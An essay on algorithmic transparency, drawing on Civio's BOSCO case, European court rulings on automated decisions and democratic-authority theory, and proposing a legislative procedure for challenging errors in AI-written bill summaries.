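Civio sometimes describes the victory too broadly. It writes in *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) that any public algorithm affecting people's rights must be transparent. The court required transparency about automated decisions, but held only that this may "on occasion" require access to the source code. Its reasoning depended on the program's importance to poor households, the lack of explanations for BOSCO's decisions, and the state's ownership of the program. An agency that bought its program and explains its decisions could try to argue that its case is different.

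### After the judgment

The Supreme Court's order was binding, but Civio still didn't have the code at the end of 2025. In August 2026, *Towards transparency of automated decisions* listed the judgment and the two documents from 2019 among Civio's case files, but not the code or any findings from it. Civio may have received the code without announcing it there.

Civio's page also reports no reassessment of the people BOSCO had turned down. The court hadn't ordered one, because Civio had asked for information, not for discounts for individual applicants. If the code eventually confirms the mistake about widows, each affected widow will still have to complain herself unless the ministry voluntarily reopens old cases.

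The judgment gives future applicants a precedent that lower courts will find hard to ignore, but its effect on other programs is mostly still to come. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reports that Civio is preparing new requests that cite the judgment, and that its priorities include algorithms in social security and public employment services. The Transparency Council had already begun to favour access to algorithms before the ruling, and the Supreme Court endorsed two of its 2024 decisions. The Ayuntamiento de Madrid, Madrid's city government, also describes a September 2016 decision that upheld two complaints about access to an algorithm.

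### What journalists add and lack

Civio was unusually well placed to find patterns in unexplained refusals, because thousands of people had used its own application. A journalist who hears from many widows refused in the same circumstances has reason to suspect the program, even if each widow assumes that she misunderstood the rules.

Civio's evidence was still not a random sample. People who qualified and got the discount had no reason to contact it, and neither did those who never questioned a refusal. The reports could therefore show that something was going wrong, but not how often it happened.

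Journalists also avoid the problem of standing, because Spain's transparency law lets anyone request information without giving a reason. Civio didn't have to find an affected person willing to spend seven years in court. The court even counted the foundation's work as a public watchdog in its favor. A similar request to a parliament would often fail.

The delay made Civio's win less useful. The discounts were 25 and 40 percent in 2018 and 35 and 50 percent by the time of the judgment, so the ministry has presumably changed the code since Civio's request. The current code might be correct even if the 2018 version wasn't. To find out why BOSCO refused someone in 2018, Civio would need the version used then, which the ministry may not have kept.

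A confidentiality duty could also prevent a widow's lawyer from quoting the relevant lines of code. Civio could probably still report that BOSCO treats widows wrongly, and its description of the mistake should help the widow show a serious possibility of error.

### Would source code be enough for a trained model?

Programmers wrote BOSCO's rules by hand, so a mistake about widows should be visible in the code. A trained model's code usually contains only the method of calculation. Its results also depend on weights, which are numbers learned from data during training and usually stored in a separate file.

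A very small model shows the difference. Let $x_1$ equal 1 if an applicant has a low income and $x_2$ equal 1 if she is a widow, with 0 otherwise. The program grants the discount if

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2>0$$

For a widow with a low income, both inputs are 1. With weights of 2 and −1, the total is 1 and she gets the discount. With weights of 1 and −2, the total is −1 and she doesn't. The source code is the same in both cases, so a journalist with only the code couldn't tell which result she would get.

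If a model had only two weights, publishing them would be enough to show how it makes decisions. A large language model has billions, and even experts can't generally predict its answers by reading them. If the ministry had trained a model on BOSCO's past decisions, the model would probably have learned to refuse widows. Its weights wouldn't show why, and the best place to find the reason would be the training data.

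The arguments that won access to BOSCO's code would be weaker for training data and model weights. The code contained no personal data, whereas records of past applicants would contain a lot of it, and removing names might not conceal the applicants' identities. If a company had supplied the model, it could claim a commercial interest that the ministry lacked. If the ministry only paid for access to a model on the company's servers, it wouldn't have the weights to disclose. The court cited a 2022 equality law that tells public bodies to promote safeguards covering algorithms' design and training data where technically feasible, but this does not amount to a right to see the data.

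Testing the behaviour of a model of this kind would be more useful. Journalists could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether the applicant is a widow, and compare the results. They could also request the model's version, the instructions officials gave it and the results of earlier tests. Freedom of information law may well cover those records, because they already exist. It doesn't normally entitle anyone to run new tests, so legislators would have to create that right.

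## A challenge procedure for a legislature, worked through

Suppose a legislature creates a right that Civio lacked, the right to run new tests, and its AI tools pass them all. The summaries are accurate, and a chatbot gives members good advice when they ask how to vote. The members would still have no duty to follow that advice. David Estlund, an American philosopher, has explained why no such duty arises with human experts.

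### Why being right isn't enough

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than most what to do. He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that these people may therefore rule. A doctor may know best what a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government.

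On his account, a justification for power has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including reasonable views that are mistaken. In an exchange on Cato Unbound (2006), he argues that without such a test, the right of Catholics to rule everyone else would depend only on whether they are right about the law. The argument is no better for economists. People could reasonably worry that highly educated voters share a moral blind spot that nobody has identified yet, and they could worry about a language model for the same reason.

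The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too, and that a panel of economists blocking a tariff would protect consumers from a majority that may know less about tariffs. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority bosses people as much as such a panel would, and that some bosses are legitimate, but he argued that knowing best doesn't make a boss legitimate.

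A better reply starts from the people harmed by a careless decision. Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, on Bet On It, discusses the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument that incompetence can disqualify people from power even if competence doesn't entitle anyone to it. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a man on a hunch, it would wrong him even if he happened to be guilty. By the same reasoning, members of a legislature wrong the people who have to live under a law if they receive a reliable finding about the bill and vote without reading it. Brennan concludes that badly informed citizens shouldn't vote, but a legislature can take the far milder step of making its members answer the finding.

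Estlund agrees with part of this. He argues that if democracy were valuable only because it is fair, a coin toss would do just as well, since it also gives everyone an equal chance. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. A vote in parliament likewise has authority partly because the procedure tends to produce good decisions, and false summaries make good decisions less likely.

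The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's test would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. That may be a serious problem for the test, but a legislature can reject rule by software without it, on the grounds that voters elected its members and not the model.

Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* gives a more practical reason for caution. Obeying an expert helps people only if they can follow the expert's directions more reliably than they can weigh the reasons themselves. A member with an AI summary of a short clause seldom meets that condition, because checking the clause is faster than checking the model.

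Taken together, these arguments favour giving experts power over the accuracy of a summary but not over the vote.

### Two courts on human control

In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws respect the constitution, ruled on a provision that lets agencies make decisions about individuals with an algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC). Senators had objected that officials would hand over their judgement to software. The Council upheld the provision because of its safeguards. An agency must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. When someone appeals, the agency must reconsider the decision without relying solely on the algorithm.

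The Council added that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the agency controls and validates the changes.

The Italian rulings came from a dispute over an algorithm that the education ministry used in 2016 to assign thousands of teachers to schools. *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency* (Monterossi, 2019) describes how the algorithm sent top-ranked teachers far from home to teach subjects and levels they hadn't requested, while colleagues with lower scores got the posts they wanted. *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (Iorio, 2026) reports that the ministry refused to release the program, arguing that it was only source code and that intellectual property rules protected it.

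Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted that agencies may use algorithms. In ruling 2270 of April 2019, it required that people be able to know and understand the algorithm's rule and that judges be able to examine it fully. In ruling 8472 of December 2019, it added that a human must be able to confirm or override the result. Italy has since written these principles into its public contracts code, as Carloni (2024) explains in *Transparency Within the Artificial Administration*.

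Both courts were dealing with agencies that make decisions about individuals, which a committee's summary does not do. The Council of State has since distinguished algorithmic decisions from software that supports a human decision, in a ruling that Benelli (2025) quotes. An AI summary would normally count as support, so a legislature would have to adopt these safeguards itself. The French condition on learning software is especially useful because a supplier can change a model overnight. A committee should use only a version that its own staff have tested.

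### One false sentence

In this invented example, a housing bill stops landlords from evicting tenants without a reason. Clause 3 protects "the tenant of a dwelling". Clause 12 defines "dwelling" by reference to an older planning act, whose definition excludes flats in converted offices. The committee's AI tool produces a summary that includes the sentence "The bill protects all private tenants."

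This is a realistic mistake. In *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context*, Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues (2024) warn that bills often rely on other texts for definitions and exceptions, and that language models neglect conditions and words such as "and" and "or". A model that never received the planning act couldn't have found the exclusion.

The legislature in this example publishes the summary twelve working days before the vote and has the following timetable:

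| Working day | Step | Official responsible | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disclose the use of AI | Committee clerk | On publication of the summary |
| 1–5 | Receive challenges | Registrar of challenges | Five days, to guarantee a finding before the vote |
| 6 | Triage | Registrar | One day |
| 6 | Put a notice on the disputed text | Committee clerk | Two hours after triage |
| 7–9 | Make an expert finding | Chair of the expert panel | Three days |
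| 10 | Correct the summary | Committee clerk | One day |
| 11 | Respond in writing | Committee chair | One day |
| 12 | Read out the finding and response, then hold the vote | Presiding officer | Before the vote |

**Disclosure.** The clerk labels the summary as AI-written, names the model's version, links each sentence to the clauses it is based on, and stores the model's instructions and original output. Existing guidelines recommend disclosure, but the links matter more here because they take readers straight to the evidence.

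**Challenge.** On day 3 a tenant in a converted office reads the summary, follows the link and finds clause 12. She fills in a form with the sentence she disputes and the text that contradicts it. She doesn't have to prove that she would lose her home. A journalist can use the same form, and can challenge three summaries at once if they share the same omission. A member could mention the mistake to the clerk instead, but the form creates a record and starts the time limit.

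**Triage.** The registrar asks whether the sentence came from an AI tool and whether the evidence shows a serious possibility of error. Quoting clause 12 easily meets the second test. She doesn't consider whether the mistake could change the vote, because nobody could show that. If the clerk agrees that the sentence is wrong, the clerk can correct it the same day, and most disputes over obvious mistakes should end there. The registrar still publishes the concession so that others can see whether the tool keeps making the same mistake. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials could cancel individual debts without anyone outside noticing the pattern.

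Even if the clerk thinks the sentence is a fair simplification, she has to place a neutrally worded notice directly beside it, such as "Under review: see clause 12 on converted offices." Members who have already received the summary get the notice by email.

**Finding.** The panel consists of a legislative drafter, a housing lawyer and a specialist in language models. They read the clause and the planning act, then rerun the tool with and without the act. To order a correction, they must conclude the sentence is probably wrong. They may instead find that the evidence is inconclusive or that the clause itself is ambiguous. If the clause is ambiguous, the summary should describe both readings. Courts may later have to decide what the clause means, so the panel shouldn't try to settle that in three days. It has no say on whether tenants in converted offices deserve protection.

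**Correction.** The new sentence reads "The bill protects private tenants, except those in converted offices." The clerk keeps the old version visible and tells everyone who received it about the change. She also gives the registrar a list of other bills that use definitions from older acts, since the tool may have misread those too.

The committee's chair has to answer the finding in writing. He might propose an amendment, explain that the committee intended the exclusion, or say that it makes no difference to the committee's advice. The presiding officer reads out the finding and the chair's answer before the vote.

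Suppose a member then proposes to cover converted offices, and the chamber rejects the proposal by 60 votes to 40. The tenant has lost, but the members voted knowing whom they were leaving out.

### Which findings should bind

The panel in this design can order the clerk to correct a factual error or label a disputed passage, and the presiding officer must suspend a tool that fails an agreed standard. The panel can only advise on anything that bears on policy. For example, it may advise that the summary gives too little space to landlords' costs, but the committee may ignore that advice if its chair publishes the reasons.

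There is a good case for this split. A correction removes a false statement and leaves every member free to vote as before. Purely advisory findings would depend on the goodwill of the people who made the mistake, and platforms ignored most of the advisory rulings whose outcome Appeals Centre Europe could trace. The binding part also avoids Estlund's fallacy, because the panel's power comes from the chamber's vote to adopt the procedure, much as a doctor's comes from her patient's consent.

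The main difficulty is that whoever decides that a question is factual also decides whether the panel's ruling is final. "The bill protects all private tenants" is plainly a statement of fact, but "the bill protects four million tenants" is an estimate that depends on how someone counts lodgers. The choice of baseline for the 2025 US tax bill was similar. A panel with binding powers might gradually start ruling on such choices as if it were correcting factual errors. Even a neutral notice has political effects, because the words "under review" beside a government bill's summary on the day of the vote can help the opposition.

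Keeping the boundary seems worth the added complexity, because if every ruling were advisory, the clerk could leave a sentence online that everyone agrees is false. A fully advisory procedure would be simpler, though, and Meta has made large changes on advice alone.

It would be better to keep the binding category small. The panel could order a correction only if it can quote a text that contradicts the sentence and all three members agree. Two members out of three could still order a notice that gives both readings. To see what unanimity costs, take independent reviewers who are each right 80 percent of the time:

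| Rule for a binding correction | Wrong sentences corrected | Right sentences wrongly "corrected" |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three agree | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| All three agree | 51.2% | 0.8% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false corrections but misses nearly half of the real errors, although most of those would still get a notice. On a question as narrow as who falls under clause 12, reviewers should be right much more than 80 percent of the time. If each is right 95 percent of the time, a panel that must be unanimous corrects about 86 percent of the wrong sentences.

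### Who may override the panel

A binding ruling has less force in a legislature than elsewhere, because courts generally won't enforce a legislature's internal rules. The clerk has to obey the panel only while the chamber's standing orders require it. In 2025, the US Senate's majority showed how easily a chamber can get around the officials who interpret its rules.

A vote can't change whether a sentence is true, but a simple majority of the chamber should still be able to pass the bill. Deleting a notice or restoring a sentence that the panel has rejected should require more support, for example two thirds of all members in a vote that records each name. In a chamber of 100, a government with 55 seats could pass the bill alone but would need at least 12 opposition members to delete the notice.

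The two-thirds rule would also let a minority keep a mistaken notice in place, which is tolerable because a notice doesn't stop anything. More seriously, a simple majority in many parliaments can rewrite the standing orders, including the two-thirds rule. The chamber could require a two-thirds vote for that change too, but some constitutions don't allow one majority to bind a later one. In those cases, a procedure can probably guarantee no more than a recorded vote with published reasons.

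### Eighty-two million amendments

A free procedure open to everyone invites abuse, and one person can produce a great deal of text. In September 2015 Roberto Calderoli of the Northern League submitted 82,730,460 computer-generated amendments to a constitutional reform before Italy's Senate, according to The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015). His software moved commas and swapped words. In an example he gave the press, which Blitz Quotidiano reprinted, "pear" became "fruit" and then "vegetable". The rules required staff to print each amendment on its own sheet, and The Local quotes an estimate of 412 tonnes of paper.

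The staff had some warning. FIRSTonline reported that the same reform had attracted 513,449 amendments that summer, and that officials had set up a task force to catalogue them by computer because printing them could have cost almost a million euros.

Calderoli later withdrew around 10 million of his amendments. Reading the rest at one a minute, without stopping, would have taken about 138 years. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, declared the remaining amendments inadmissible, arguing, according to Adnkronos, that they could otherwise block parliamentary business indefinitely.

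Challenges are easier to contain than amendments because each one must point to an existing sentence. An amendment can propose any wording, so a program can produce new ones without limit. If a summary has 30 sentences, 50,000 challenges concern at most 30 of them, and the registrar can merge the challenges to each sentence into one question for the panel.

If thousands of people challenge the same sentence, a good argument could still be lost among the bad ones. Software can help by grouping near-duplicates, and the IPU describes an AI system that the Italian Senate introduced experimentally to manage amendments. But such tools can miss a single decisive word, so the registrar should read at least one challenge from each group, and a few more at random from the large ones.

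A limit of, say, three open challenges per person would also help. The registrar would have to verify names but could keep them confidential, because a staff member who reports an error may fear for her job. A fee would be a worse filter, since it would deter the tenant much more than a lobby group. Rejecting every challenge written with AI would also be a mistake, because the sentence that conflicts with clause 12 is wrong whether a person or a chatbot finds the conflict.

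Grasso's solution worked because one official could reject everything at once. Giving a registrar that power is risky, because she might reject a true complaint along with the junk. She should publish every rejection, and a panel member from outside her office should reread a random sample of them.

### Delay and haste

A challenge never postpones the vote by itself, so an opposition party would gain little by filing one on day 5 to hold up the bill. If the panel hasn't finished by then, the notice stays and members vote knowing that the question is open. The registrar also accepts challenges after day 5 but doesn't promise a finding before the vote.

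Governments have more reason to hurry, and a majority that wanted to avoid the panel could hold the vote on day 4. If a bill has less than twelve working days before the vote, the clerk may therefore circulate an AI summary only after a named member of staff has checked it against the bill. Members can still hold an early vote under this rule.

Officials might also stall, so if the clerk misses the deadline for a correction, the registrar removes the disputed sentence herself. With access to the committee's web page, she doesn't need the clerk's cooperation, whereas European platforms can lose a dispute by default and carry on as before.

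### Loyalists and inattentive readers

Parties will try to get their own people onto the panel. Suppose that the legislature has a list of twelve experts, that four are loyal to the majority, and that the registrar draws three by lot for each dispute. There are 220 possible panels. Loyalists fill all three seats in 4 of them (2 percent) and hold at least two seats in 52 (24 percent). They have at least one seat in

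$$1-\frac{\binom{8}{3}}{\binom{12}{3}}=1-\frac{56}{220}\approx75\%$$

of cases. Under the unanimity rule, the loyalists could hardly ever force a false correction, but a single one could block a true correction three times out of four. The other two members could still order a notice and publish their reasons, which makes the power to label worth protecting.

Cross-party nomination of experts would limit the number of loyalists. The registrar also needs protection, because she decides which challenges reach the panel. A single fixed term would help, as would requiring a two-thirds vote of the chamber to dismiss her.

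None of this makes members read the correction. Members are presumably as prone to automation bias as other people, and a busy member may remember "all private tenants" from the first version. On Estlund's view, that would weaken the vote's authority. He writes that juries would lose the qualities that give them authority if jurors made little effort.

Reading the finding aloud should reach some members who never opened the email. The committee could also have a clerk, rather than the tool, write the few sentences that matter most, such as who the bill covers, what it costs and when it starts. This would take perhaps half an hour. The tool could then summarise the 80 pages of evidence, where it saves far more time.

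### How much work this would be

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the tool produces 2,000 summaries a year and 5 percent contain a serious error. That makes 100 wrong summaries. If challengers find 40 of them, 60 remain among the other 1,960. A random audit of 200 should then catch

$$200\times\frac{60}{1{,}960}\approx6$$

and 54 would remain. By luck alone, the audit would usually find between 2 and 10. Six is a modest catch, but it also shows that about 3 percent of the unchallenged summaries are wrong. The margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the number of errors that challengers missed could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 105.

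A targeted check can do better. Suppose 100 of the unchallenged summaries concern bills that borrow definitions from older acts, and 20 of those summaries repeat the mistake about converted offices in some form. Staff would know to check this group only because a tenant had complained about one sentence. By checking all 100, they would find more than three times as many errors as the random audit with half the work.

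The workload seems manageable. If checking a summary against its bill takes an hour, the audit takes 200 hours. If challengers make 400 distinct complaints, including the 40 good ones, and the registrar spends 15 minutes on each, that adds 100 hours. If 50 disputes reach the panel and each takes its three members four hours apiece, that adds 600 hours. The total is 900 hours, a little over half of one full-time job. Many more complaints would raise the total quickly, since 10,000 distinct ones would take the registrar 2,500 hours.

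An audit can also show when to suspend the tool. For this, auditors should sample the summaries as the tool produced them, before any corrections. Suppose the chamber tolerates a 5 percent error rate. If 20 out of 200 summaries are wrong, the estimate is 10 percent with a margin of about 4 points, so the tool is almost certainly over the limit and the presiding officer has to suspend it within a day. If 12 are wrong, the estimate is 6 percent with a margin of about 3 points, and she should order a larger sample before suspending the tool for every committee.
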